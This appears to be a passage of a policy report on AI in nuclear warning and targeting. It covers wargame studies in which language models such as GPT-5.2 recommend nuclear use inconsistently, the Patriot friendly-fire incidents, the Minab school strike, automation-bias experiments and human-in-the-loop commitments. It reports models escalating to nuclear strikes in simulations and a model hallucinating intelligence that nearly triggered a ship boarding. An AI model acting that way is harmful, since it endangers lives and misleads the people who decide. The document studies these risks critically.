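All five answers to an escalation prompt agreed in only 43 per cent of cases, ranging from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. This is a strict test, because a model that gave its usual answer 85 per cent of the time would give it in all five runs in only about 44 per cent of cases (0.85⁵). More worryingly, in 24 per cent of cases the five answers included both a nuclear and a non-nuclear option. An officer who asked once would see one confident recommendation and not know that asking again might change it from non-nuclear to nuclear.

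The researchers used a setting that adds considerable randomness to the model's choice of words, and they shuffled the order of the options each time. A command could reduce the randomness to get the same answer more often, but the officer would then not see when the evidence left the decision finely balanced.

The list of options also restricted the answers. It included no way to ask for more information, consult allies or send a private message. When Jensen and colleagues reran a sample of prompts with "none of the above" added, models chose it in 19 per cent of escalation answers and in 14 of 24 answers on arms control. All 14 proposed conditional cooperation. In the main run, the same models could only cooperate or refuse, so some of their refusals would probably have been conditional offers if the list had allowed them.

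### One model in three experiments

GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies, which makes it possible to compare the designs:

| Study | GPT-5.2's task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Play a leader in a contest for territory | Reached 450 or more in 9 of 14 games |
| Touchent | Advise a country that can destroy its opponent without retaliation | Launched in 93 to 100% of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five actions to a real country | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers |

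The units differ, and Touchent set the model to reason only briefly, but differences this large still make it hard to treat GPT-5.2's willingness to use nuclear weapons as fixed. Its behaviour depended on the goal, the rules and the choices available. To learn how a model would behave in a particular command centre, one would have to test it there with that centre's instructions and documents, as Jensen and colleagues recommend. The developers have since released newer models, so the scores of individual models are already partly out of date.

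### Comparing models with people

None of these three studies had human players. No human has played Payne's scenarios, so the claim in the newsletter Import AI (2026) that models use nuclear weapons more often and earlier than humans "in the same scenario" is untested. Students or officers competing for territory points, with no lives at stake, might also escalate readily. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is a poor baseline because leaders faced real consequences.

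The earlier study *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared national security experts with language models in the same two-move game about a crisis between the United States and China. The game offered 21 actions, none of them nuclear. The experts and models agreed on about half of the actions and differed systematically on the rest. How aggressive the models were varied by model and by whether the model wrote out a discussion among the players or only named the team's choices. The written discussions contained little real exchange, and the models failed to reflect differences in the players' backgrounds. The results are more mixed than Payne's summary of the study, which says that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts.

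*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reported the first widely cited experiment of this kind. According to a policy brief from Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for AI, each simulation used one of five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4-Base, Claude 2 or Llama 2) to run eight invented nations that interacted with each other. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, most models escalated, some started arms races, and in rare cases these ended in nuclear use. The escalations were sudden and followed no reliable pattern. These models are very old by 2026 standards, but later experiments have confirmed how unpredictable such systems can be.

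Payne hopes that games between models could help researchers study human crises, if they first establish where the models reason like people and where they do not. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object that such games produce data about models, not about how people behave under nuclear pressure. For now the objection holds, because the comparison Payne asks for requires running the same scenarios with human players. The objection doesn't count against using the games to study the models themselves.

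### When models held back

Models do not always escalate in these simulations. When GPT-5.2 played itself in Payne's tournament, the game lasted the full 40 turns and neither side went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. An article in War on the Rocks describes a simulated border crisis between two nuclear-armed states in which the models set their own agendas. In two runs they found ways to avoid war, even after the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. Two runs are weak evidence, but they fit the idea that a model's goals strongly affect the outcome, since the leaders in Payne's tournament had a contest to win and these models did not.

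*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence research institute RUSI, found that nuclear use in simulations usually stayed limited and that stalemates, pauses and bargaining were more common than decisive victories. Every game in Payne's tournament had a winner, but this was almost inevitable because his rules ended a game as soon as one side gained a large enough lead and gave victory to whichever side was ahead at the time limit.

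Changing the instructions can also reduce escalation. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) argues that users can do this with commercial models without retraining them. This is plausible because prompts strongly affect the results elsewhere. That sensitivity is also the main reason for caution, since if one sentence can make a model more restrained, another, perhaps in an intelligence report that staff paste into the prompt, might undo the effect. A test of such an instruction should therefore include long and alarming inputs, a deadline, and text that argues for a strike.

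### Testing a model that summarises evidence

In nearly all these experiments, researchers ask a model what to do. Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. A model in a warning centre would more probably summarise reports for the people who decide, and it could mislead them even if it recommended nothing.

In the earlier example of a satellite alarm, the chance of an attack fell from 95 to 50 per cent, too low to justify responding, when a radar failed to confirm the alarm. If a summary left out the radar result, its readers would still think the chance was 95 per cent, even if every sentence in the summary were true. A model could make this mistake even if it had never recommended a nuclear strike in any wargame.

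None of the experiments above tested whether models omit evidence when they summarize reports. Testers could check for this by writing files of, say, thirty reports, one of which contradicts the rest, and seeing whether the summary mentions the contradiction. They would need many files, since a small test can miss a rare omission. They should also vary where the contradictory report appears and how dull it sounds, since "no contacts in sector" is easier to overlook than a report of a launch.

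In Payne's simulations, each model had to forecast its opponent's next action and rate its confidence as high, medium or low. Claude's forecasts were within 50 points of the actual move 66 per cent of the time, GPT-5.2's 59 per cent and Gemini's 51 per cent. That margin is wide, since a forecaster who predicted a limited border raid (50) on every turn would be within 50 points of every conventional action on the escalation ladder. The dangerous errors were forecasts at least 200 points too low, which made up 6 per cent of Claude's forecasts, 8 per cent of Gemini's and 11 per cent of GPT-5.2's. In one game Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's repeated false threats might be hiding preparations for a real strike, but it still forecast another threat, and all-out war followed on that turn. These figures don't show whether the models' stated confidence was well calibrated.

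Researchers have measured consistency better than any other quality. Jensen and colleagues measured it across repeated runs, and Touchent across languages. Jensen and colleagues also cite Shrivastava and colleagues, who found that rewording a crisis prompt, or just running it again, changed the models' decisions. These studies all concern recommendations. To check summaries, testers could give a model the same reports in a different order or in slightly different words and compare the resulting probabilities of attack. If these ranged from 40 to 90 per cent, an honest display would show that range.

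A model's effect on the human decision-maker is the hardest thing to measure, and no model in these studies advised a human player. Other experiments have studied how people rely on machine advice. A direct test would give one group of officers the raw reports and another group the same reports with a model's summary, which in some cases would contain a planted error. It would compare how many in each group chose to wait for confirmation. If 20 per cent of officers would act too early with the reports alone and 30 per cent with a faulty summary, researchers would need about 290 officers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Few research teams can recruit that many people with experience of missile warning, although giving each officer several cases would reduce the number needed.

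## Relying on machine advice: Patriot in 2003 and Iran in 2026

Military operations provide some evidence that simulated crises cannot, because in real operations trained people act on software's output with lives at stake. In March and April 2003, American crews using Patriot, a ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles, destroyed two friendly aircraft. In February 2026, American missiles hit an Iranian school that a targeting database listed as a military site.

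*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation (an error of commission) or to miss a problem because the software did not flag it (an error of omission). The Patriot crews made errors of commission. Some of the staff who planned the strikes on Iran may have made errors of omission, though the evidence for that is much weaker.

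### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew nearby was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Patriot's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, and displayed it as heading straight for the battery. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, an electronic signal that friendly aircraft are meant to answer automatically, and got no reply. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed both airmen.

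The crew had about one minute to decide, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). If they had held their fire for part of that minute, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had taught them little about false alarms.

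The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry named eight contributory factors. Patriot's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they had to cover the many types available worldwide, but the board thought they should have matched the known Iraqi threat. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. They also lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure with no cockpit warning. If that failure disabled the whole set, the Mode 1 codes would not have helped, though the board still counted their absence as a factor.

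U.S. Central Command put more weight on the aircraft's role. Its investigators found that the failed IFF had led Patriot to misidentify the Tornado, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). That explanation is accurate but incomplete, because a missing reply is weak evidence when friendly aircraft vastly outnumber enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted some 41,000 coalition flights during the war and nine enemy ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged, or more than 4,000 flights for each missile. If one friendly aircraft in a hundred failed to answer the challenge and no enemy missile ever answered it, there would still be more than 40 silent friendly aircraft for every enemy missile. The rest of the evidence had to come from the flight path, and the broad criteria made that evidence weak as well.

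### The F/A-18

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted an extra check before it fired again, so they kept the launchers on standby while the software stayed in automatic mode, in which it fires unless a person stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains how this went wrong. Hawley is an Army psychologist who led a study of the shootdowns and had worked on Patriot since the 1970s.

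On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. While searching for the nonexistent missile, the interceptor's seeker found a Navy F/A-18. The interceptor hit the aircraft and killed its pilot.

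According to Central Command's summary, in a press report kept by the AI Incident Database, the battery mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile. Hawley's account is more detailed, and his team had read the inquiry documents, but he published it fourteen years after the incident. Whichever account is right, the human step that the commanders had added could protect people only if the director knew what his order would do. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the evidence looked much clearer afterwards than it had at the time.

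### Why the crews trusted the system

American Patriot units engaged eleven targets in the war. Nine were ballistic missiles and two were friendly aircraft, so 18 per cent of the engagements were mistakes. The coalition flew 41,000 flights, so the same two mistakes amount to about one per 20,000 flights. A tester who used the second figure could have called the system almost perfect. The only target these units engaged as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado, one of the two friendly aircraft, so the software for identifying such missiles led to no correct engagements in the war.

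*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) traces the shootdowns to decisions others had made years earlier, not simply to careless crews. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but the developers never fully dealt with the problem and crew training did not cover it. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991 made the Army more confident. The Army's inquiry criticised training that consisted of "rote drills" rather than practice in judgment. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for twelve years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had atrophied.

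An engineer told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost nothing friendly would have been flying that high, and in a nuclear war the Army would have accepted a high risk of error. Those assumptions no longer held for Patriot, which works at lower altitudes among friendly jets, so software that made sense for nuclear war became dangerous in a conventional one. Adapting a conventional tool for nuclear warning would also put it to a use its designers had not planned for.

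After 2003, the Army accepted that the system could be wrong, added oversight of decisions to fire, and began teaching crews how to question a classification. Yet when Hawley wrote in 2017, crews still made the same kinds of mistake in tests whenever events didn't follow the script. Training was hardly longer than before, and soldiers moved to other jobs before they became proficient. He concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is, in practice, a fully automated one.

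### AI in the war with Iran

Agahi notes that the American military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. The fullest public account of how it did so is a Bloomberg investigation, which the Los Angeles Times published as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It is based on interviews with more than two dozen people, nearly all unnamed, including officials directly involved in the Pentagon's inquiry.

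The main tool was the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. Maven combines more than 150 sources of data in one picture, and staff use it for tasks from choosing targets to commanding operations. They use it after the intelligence has come in and before the later reviews. In earlier wars, staff took hours to prepare a list of proposed targets and check it against the aims of an operation. When they prepared for the attack on Iran, much of this work took several minutes.

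American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The administration's demand for an overwhelming attack required this pace, though Maven made it easier to reach.

### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The New York Times (2026) reported that by 11 March a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. Two sources told Reuters (2026) that outdated targeting data might be the reason for the strike. United Nations investigators concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to call it a war crime, and that the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence".

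The Pentagon has not published its full inquiry, although officials say it has been nearly complete for months. Advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to hold it back until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The account below therefore relies on officials' descriptions of the inquiry.

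The strongest evidence concerns the targeting data. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Just Security, an American legal publication, dates the school's separation from the base to between 2013 and 2016. Commercial satellite images show walls and separate entrances by 2017, and brightly painted walls beside a football pitch in 2018. In 2019 an American analyst recorded changes to the site in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as a Guard facility.

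The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* repeats a New York Times finding that targeting staff relied on imagery about seven years old that did not show the school. But an image from 2019 should have shown the walls and the pitch. The imagery may have been older than reported, or staff may have looked at it without recognising a school.

Targets normally pass through intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders, and the accounts describe the Minab site as going through this process. It is not known what each reviewer saw. Officials say nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams examined the site. Such a review was routine but not compulsory, and Hegseth had cut these teams by about 90 per cent. Central Command's own team had gone from ten people to one. If a basic check takes half an hour, checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, which is more than twelve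 working weeks for one person and a little over a week for ten. The investigators could not say whether a review would have caught the mistake, but images of a playground are the kind of evidence these teams were meant to look for.

### What part AI played

Staff entered the site into Maven with its existing, incorrect label, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. It is unclear from public accounts whether an algorithm ranked the site highly or people selected it using Maven's screens. In either case, the labeling error preceded the recommendation, and no evidence suggests that AI produced the label.

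Officials told Bloomberg that some of Central Command's staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, and that it was unclear why they expected this. If so, they made an error of omission by taking the lack of a flag as a sign that the intelligence had been checked. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The company has an interest in saying so, but its answer is compatible with the officials' account, because people can rely too much on software that works as designed. According to a person familiar with the matter, Palantir has since enabled Maven to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. This suggests that the earlier version could not do so, or not well.

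CNN's reporting gave a different account. Three sources told the network that the target-development platform did contain alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). On this account, the machine's advice was sound and people rejected it. The two accounts can both be true if the alerts were in a different program from Maven, or if the people who dismissed them were not the people who later trusted the list. Only the full inquiry could settle this, and the remedy depends on the answer, because better alerts would help staff who never received one but not staff who ignored them.

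The strike could easily have happened without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the military's databases still had the embassy at an old address, and no AI was involved. The best argument against Maven is that it speeds up targeting. Even if the share of bad entries in a database stays the same, a military that attacks ten times as many targets in a day will hit ten times as many wrong ones, and each target gets less attention. Agahi uses Minab to illustrate the danger of relying on AI-generated assessments without verifying the underlying intelligence. There is good evidence that the intelligence was not verified. So far, the evidence that staff relied on AI-generated assessments is that some of them assumed a check was taking place.

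### Experiments with machine advice

Investigators of a single accident can seldom tell how people would have acted without the software, but experiments can compare people's decisions with and without it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, reports one of the largest such experiments on a military task, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They gave a first answer, received advice from either a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer.

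The results depended on how much the participants knew about AI. Those who knew least were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. Short introductory courses might therefore make staff who know little about AI more prone to automation bias. But Horowitz and Kahn did not assign knowledge at random, so people who had chosen to learn about AI may have differed in other ways too. The participants were also members of the public, with nothing to lose by a wrong answer.

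Studies of professionals give mixed results. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested 1,345 Dutch civil servants and found that they followed an algorithm's prediction no more readily than the same prediction from a human expert. This does not rule out overreliance on algorithms, because people who trusted both sources too readily would produce the same result.

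In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The most experienced group classified 82 per cent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For the least experienced group, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent. Experience helped, but wrong suggestions still misled even the most experienced radiologists in work they did every day.

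### Rejecting sound advice

People also make the opposite mistake of relying too little on machine advice. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) that people who had seen an algorithm make errors became less willing to use it, even when they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster.

The most serious military example is from July 1988, when the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded the aircraft climbing steadily, but members of the crew, believing they were under attack, reported that it was descending towards them. The crew shot down the airliner because they trusted the display too little, the opposite of the mistake that led to the loss of the Tornado.

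Organisations can go from trusting automation too much to trusting it too little. After a Patriot battery shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a battery to ask permission first. No more missiles came, so the restriction did no harm, but it could have left troops undefended. He also warns that operators who distrust the automation may intervene too much during a mass attack, when the automation is most useful.

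General advice to trust the machine more, or less, is of limited use because the right choice depends on whether the case is familiar. Suppose that software is right in 95 per cent of cases and an officer in 80 per cent, and that their errors are independent. They will disagree in about 23 of 100 cases, and the software will be right in 19 of these, so the officer should usually defer to it. Now suppose that in unfamiliar cases the software is right only half the time, while the officer is still right 80 per cent of the time. They will disagree in 50 of 100 such cases, and the software will be right in only 10. The officer therefore needs some way of recognising an unfamiliar case. Petrov did this in 1983, partly because five missiles did not look like the start of a war, but he had no display that could show him the case was unfamiliar.

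### Which remedies work

The evidence for training with deliberate machine errors is encouraging. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with a program that diagnosed faults. Those who experienced occasional wrong diagnoses during training later checked the program's advice more thoroughly than the others, although still not completely. The sample was small and the setting was not military. But in the full version of its Patriot study, quoted by Hawley, the Defense Science Board recommended much the same approach, with training on confusing scenarios that included "unbriefed surprises". The surprises would have to keep changing, or crews would learn them as another drill.

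Asking people to record their own judgment first can also reduce over-reliance. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two other designs that made people stop and think before accepting an AI suggestion. In the experiment, which had 199 participants in total, people who used one of these designs followed wrong suggestions less often than people who only saw an explanation with the advice. Participants disliked the designs that helped most, so a busy command might be tempted to switch them off. In a warning centre, an officer could enter a rough probability from the direct sensor data before opening the software's assessment. This takes seconds and leaves a record for investigators.

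An experiment with professionals supports *displaying uncertainty*. John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration*, put 30 instructor pilots in a simulator with a neural network that advised them on ice forming on the aircraft. Half knew only the network's overall reliability. The other half also saw its confidence change from moment to moment, and they stalled less often and were quicker to abandon a response that was not working. But this remedy depends on accurate confidence figures, which software that has never been exposed to a real attack may not be able to provide.

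The most common form of *independent review*, adding a second person, has the weakest experimental support. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Linda Skitka and colleagues, 2000) compared pairs with individuals in a simulated flying task. Pairs were just as likely as individuals to follow a wrong instruction (an error of commission) or to miss a problem that the system had not flagged (an error of omission). Two people watching the same display are both exposed to its faults. The study also found that teaching participants about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not of omission, which is discouraging if Bloomberg's account of Minab is right.

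Review works better when the reviewer has different information. Officers in 1979 and 1980 rejected false alarms because they could compare NORAD's display with the sensors. At Minab, the analyst's 2019 note provided such information, but the people who approved the target apparently never saw it. A second reviewer with access to that note would probably have helped more than several reviewers with access only to the database.

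### How far this applies to nuclear warning

Nuclear warning differs from all of these cases because real attacks are so rare. Participants in an experiment see dozens of cases in an hour, so they learn how often the software is wrong. A warning crew may spend a career without seeing an attack. The general who commissioned the study of the Patriot shootdowns described the problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". It is hard to predict which error this would encourage. Crews who see the software handle routine launches correctly year after year may come to trust it too much. But every alarm of a nuclear attack so far has been false, and an officer who has come to expect false alarms might dismiss a real one.

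The more experienced radiologists did better, but their experience was in reading scans. A president is more senior than any experiment's volunteers and has authority and political judgment, but has little practice in interpreting sensor data and should not be expected to resist a faulty assessment as a specialist might. The assessment would also reach the president through officers who may already have accepted it, and the president could not easily tell whether they had checked it.

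Stricter procedures are the best reason to expect fewer mistakes in nuclear command. The crew that shot down the Tornado had one radar, a poor radio connection and a minute to decide. A nuclear warning goes to several command posts and normally involves two types of sensor and a telephone conference. But the Patriot crew also followed its procedures, and they contributed to the mistake. If CNN's sources are right, staff in the Iran war skipped a software-prompted check because they were in a hurry. Nuclear crews would be under more pressure than those staff were.

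The results would also be harder to reverse, because nobody can recall a ballistic missile. Patriot's operators can abort an interceptor in flight, which is why the Army board blamed the tactical director for letting his continue. High stakes might make officers more careful with a machine's advice, and some research on distrust of algorithms suggests they do. However, most experiments offer a safe way to be cautious, such as ordering another test. An officer who believes missiles will land in ten minutes may see waiting as the reckless choice, and no experiment with volunteers can reproduce that.

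## What the human in the loop has to do

The crew that shot down the Tornado and the staff who approved the Minab target were all humans in the loop, since no missile flew until they made a decision. Governments still present the human in the loop as their main safeguard against AI in nuclear command. How much protection this gives depends on what that person has to do, which the official commitments mostly do not specify.

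### The American rule

The fullest American commitment is in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, where the Biden administration promised that a person would stay "in the loop" for every action "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. "Informing" covers what comes before a decision, including the sensor data, assessments and options that reach the president, and "executing" covers what follows it, such as composing and sending the launch order.

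Later American wording has less to do with informing decisions. In the defence authorisation act for 2025, Congress made it national policy that AI must not undermine the principle of requiring "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear weapons. The passage appears in *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists. The principle concerns carrying out a decision, so a program could write the president's entire briefing without violating it. The provision is also a statement of policy, and such statements normally carry no penalty.

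In March 2025, General Cotton used different terms again, telling the Senate that AI "will remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans". Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, presents this statement as a model for other nuclear powers. It places humans above AI in rank, but a subordinate can still determine what a superior believes.

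These differences may not reflect a change of policy, because Cotton was describing his command's plans and Congress was protecting one principle among several. A future administration could still point to the narrower versions if it wanted more freedom. Other guidance is hard to find. *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (Hirsh, 2025) quotes Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists as saying there was "no standing guidance, as far as we can tell, inside the Pentagon" on putting AI into NC3. Such guidance could exist but be secret.

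### Why "informing" reaches further than launch authority

In the spring of 2026, a false report from a language model nearly led American troops to board a Chinese ship. CNN broke the story in September, and the Japanese business magazine Toyo Keizai's *米中AI覇権競争には軍事衝突のリスクが潜んでいた* retells it. The military had received intelligence that the ship, then in Middle Eastern waters, was secretly carrying components for nuclear weapons. Aircraft took off with armed troops to stop the ship and seize the cargo.

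Minutes before the operation was due to start, officials still looking for corroboration found that the intelligence was an AI hallucination. An analyst in special operations had used a language model that misidentified the cargo as nuclear material. The model had apparently combined classified signals intelligence with information from the internet. A wrongful boarding would have been a serious incident between two nuclear powers. One person familiar with the episode said it could have caused a war with China, though that is a guess, since both governments would still have had many chances to stop the escalation.

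Human commanders had full authority over the operation throughout, but they did not have a true report until the last few minutes. A rule about informing the decision might have helped them if it had required somebody to check the model's claim before the aircraft took off. A rule about who may give the order would not have helped.

The American wording of 2022 leaves it unclear which reports such a rule would cover. On a narrow reading, the actions "critical to informing" the president are the formal ones, such as the NORAD commander's assessment of an attack. On a wide reading, they include any report that could change the president's mind about what an enemy is doing, even a summary an analyst writes for someone else's briefing. The wide reading serves the rule's purpose better, but it covers an enormous number of systems. According to Shanahan, the Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate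 NC3 systems, and a "staggering" number of others feed or could feed into them.

"In the loop" is vague too. If it only requires a person to act before a report moves on, an officer who forwards a model's summary without reading it satisfies the rule. The drafters almost certainly did not intend that, but the sentence does not rule it out.

### What other nuclear powers have promised

Britain and France made almost the same promise as the United States. In a joint paper submitted to the United Nations in 2022, the three governments promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. The paper does not mention AI, which may be an advantage, because the promise then applies to any software. In its defence AI strategy that year, Britain also promised to keep its nuclear weapons under human political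 control at all times, however it used AI in its strategic systems.

The State Department tried to get many other countries to endorse this wording. Shanahan notes that its first draft of a multinational declaration on responsible military AI included the language on informing and executing. The final version does not mention nuclear weapons. The Trump administration has not rescinded the declaration, according to the Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, but this makes little difference for nuclear command.

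China's commitment is narrower. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is not binding and does not cover the information behind the decision. Christopher Ford, a former American arms control official, explains in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* (2026) that the leaders were addressing the popular fear that a government might let a machine decide whether to start a nuclear war. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to do this. If so, the two leaders gave up very little by making the promise. Scharre and Depp's *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* still calls it a valuable first step, and it can at least give later negotiators agreed wording to build on.

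Russia joined neither the 2022 paper nor the 2024 statement. Its best-known automated system, Perimeter, dates from the 1980s. By most accounts, officers would switch it on in a crisis, and if it then detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership, a small duty crew in a bunker would be able to send the launch order. This keeps a human in the loop, but that guarantees little if the humans are a few junior officers with no source of information besides the system itself.

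| Commitment | Made by | What people must control | Covers informing the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | United States | Informing and carrying out the president's decisions | Yes |
| Joint paper, 2022 | United States, Britain, France | Informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use | Yes |
| Leaders' statement, November 2024 | United States, China | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
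| Defence authorisation act for 2025 | United States | Carrying out the president's decisions | No |

On 19 November 2026, Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and issued a joint declaration. It reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). The meeting was an obvious chance to bring Russia into the 2024 promise. However, *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) lists agreements on United Nations reform, fuel supplies, the reach of international courts and the vow on nuclear war, but none on AI.

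### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have cooperated more on AI in general than on AI in nuclear command. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The quoted passages differ mainly in vocabulary, since the White House now calls the technology "super intelligence". Neither passage mentions nuclear weapons.

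The United States and China have not yet decided what the channel will carry. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Each government, he said, would first have to make its own companies report such incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, said that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders. It should also reach the warning centres. Norway announced its 1995 research rocket weeks before the launch, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews.

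Before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, the day after the meeting, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".

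This promise covers far more than nuclear weapons, but its terms are weaker. Being "involved" in a decision is a weaker requirement than having "control" of it. The first half of the promise applies to any military decision, but the second applies only to major actions, and nobody has defined "major". The wording also comes from one official's account of a private meeting. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua that Xi told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", which is a more general aim. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails". *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the pledge will work. It is unclear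 whether the new dialogue held its own session in November, as both governments had planned.

### Eight tasks

None of these texts describes the work of the person in the loop, but the false alarms, the Patriot shootdowns and the warning-time calculations suggest what it would have to include. If software in a warning centre reports missiles heading for North America, people have eight tasks, roughly in this order.

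1. Check that the sources are independent. Software can trace the sensors, links and programs behind each report and mark any that two reports share. It cannot rule out a shared fault that is missing from its own records, such as the faulty chip of June 1980.

2. Ask what is missing. Software can work out which radars should have detected a missile by now and list those that have reported nothing. It cannot list evidence to which it has no connection, such as the analyst's note on the Minab site, or a conversation between two foreign ministers an hour earlier.

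3. Judge the adversary's intent. AI can collect an opponent's statements, exercises and troop movements in seconds, and set out several readings of them. It cannot observe what a leader has decided in private. Sam Winter-Levy, a researcher interviewed by 80,000 Hours, argues that nuclear confrontations depend less on who has more weapons than on who is willing to run more risk. Satellites can count weapons, but willingness to run risks leaves few traces that a sensor could pick up.

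4. Consider other explanations. A program can quickly produce a long list of innocent causes, including a space launch, sunlit clouds, test data and a cyberattack. It cannot know that the list is complete. Suppose it gives an attack a probability of 70 per cent and divides the other 30 among causes on its list. An officer who thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the true cause is not on the list should lower the probability of attack to 56 per cent (0.8 × 70). The Moon at Thule and the chip at NORAD would both have been missing from any list written the day before.

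5. Set the values behind the options. Software can show how its ranking changes with the harm assigned to each possible mistake, but choosing those values is a political act. A president should do it in peacetime, with time to argue.

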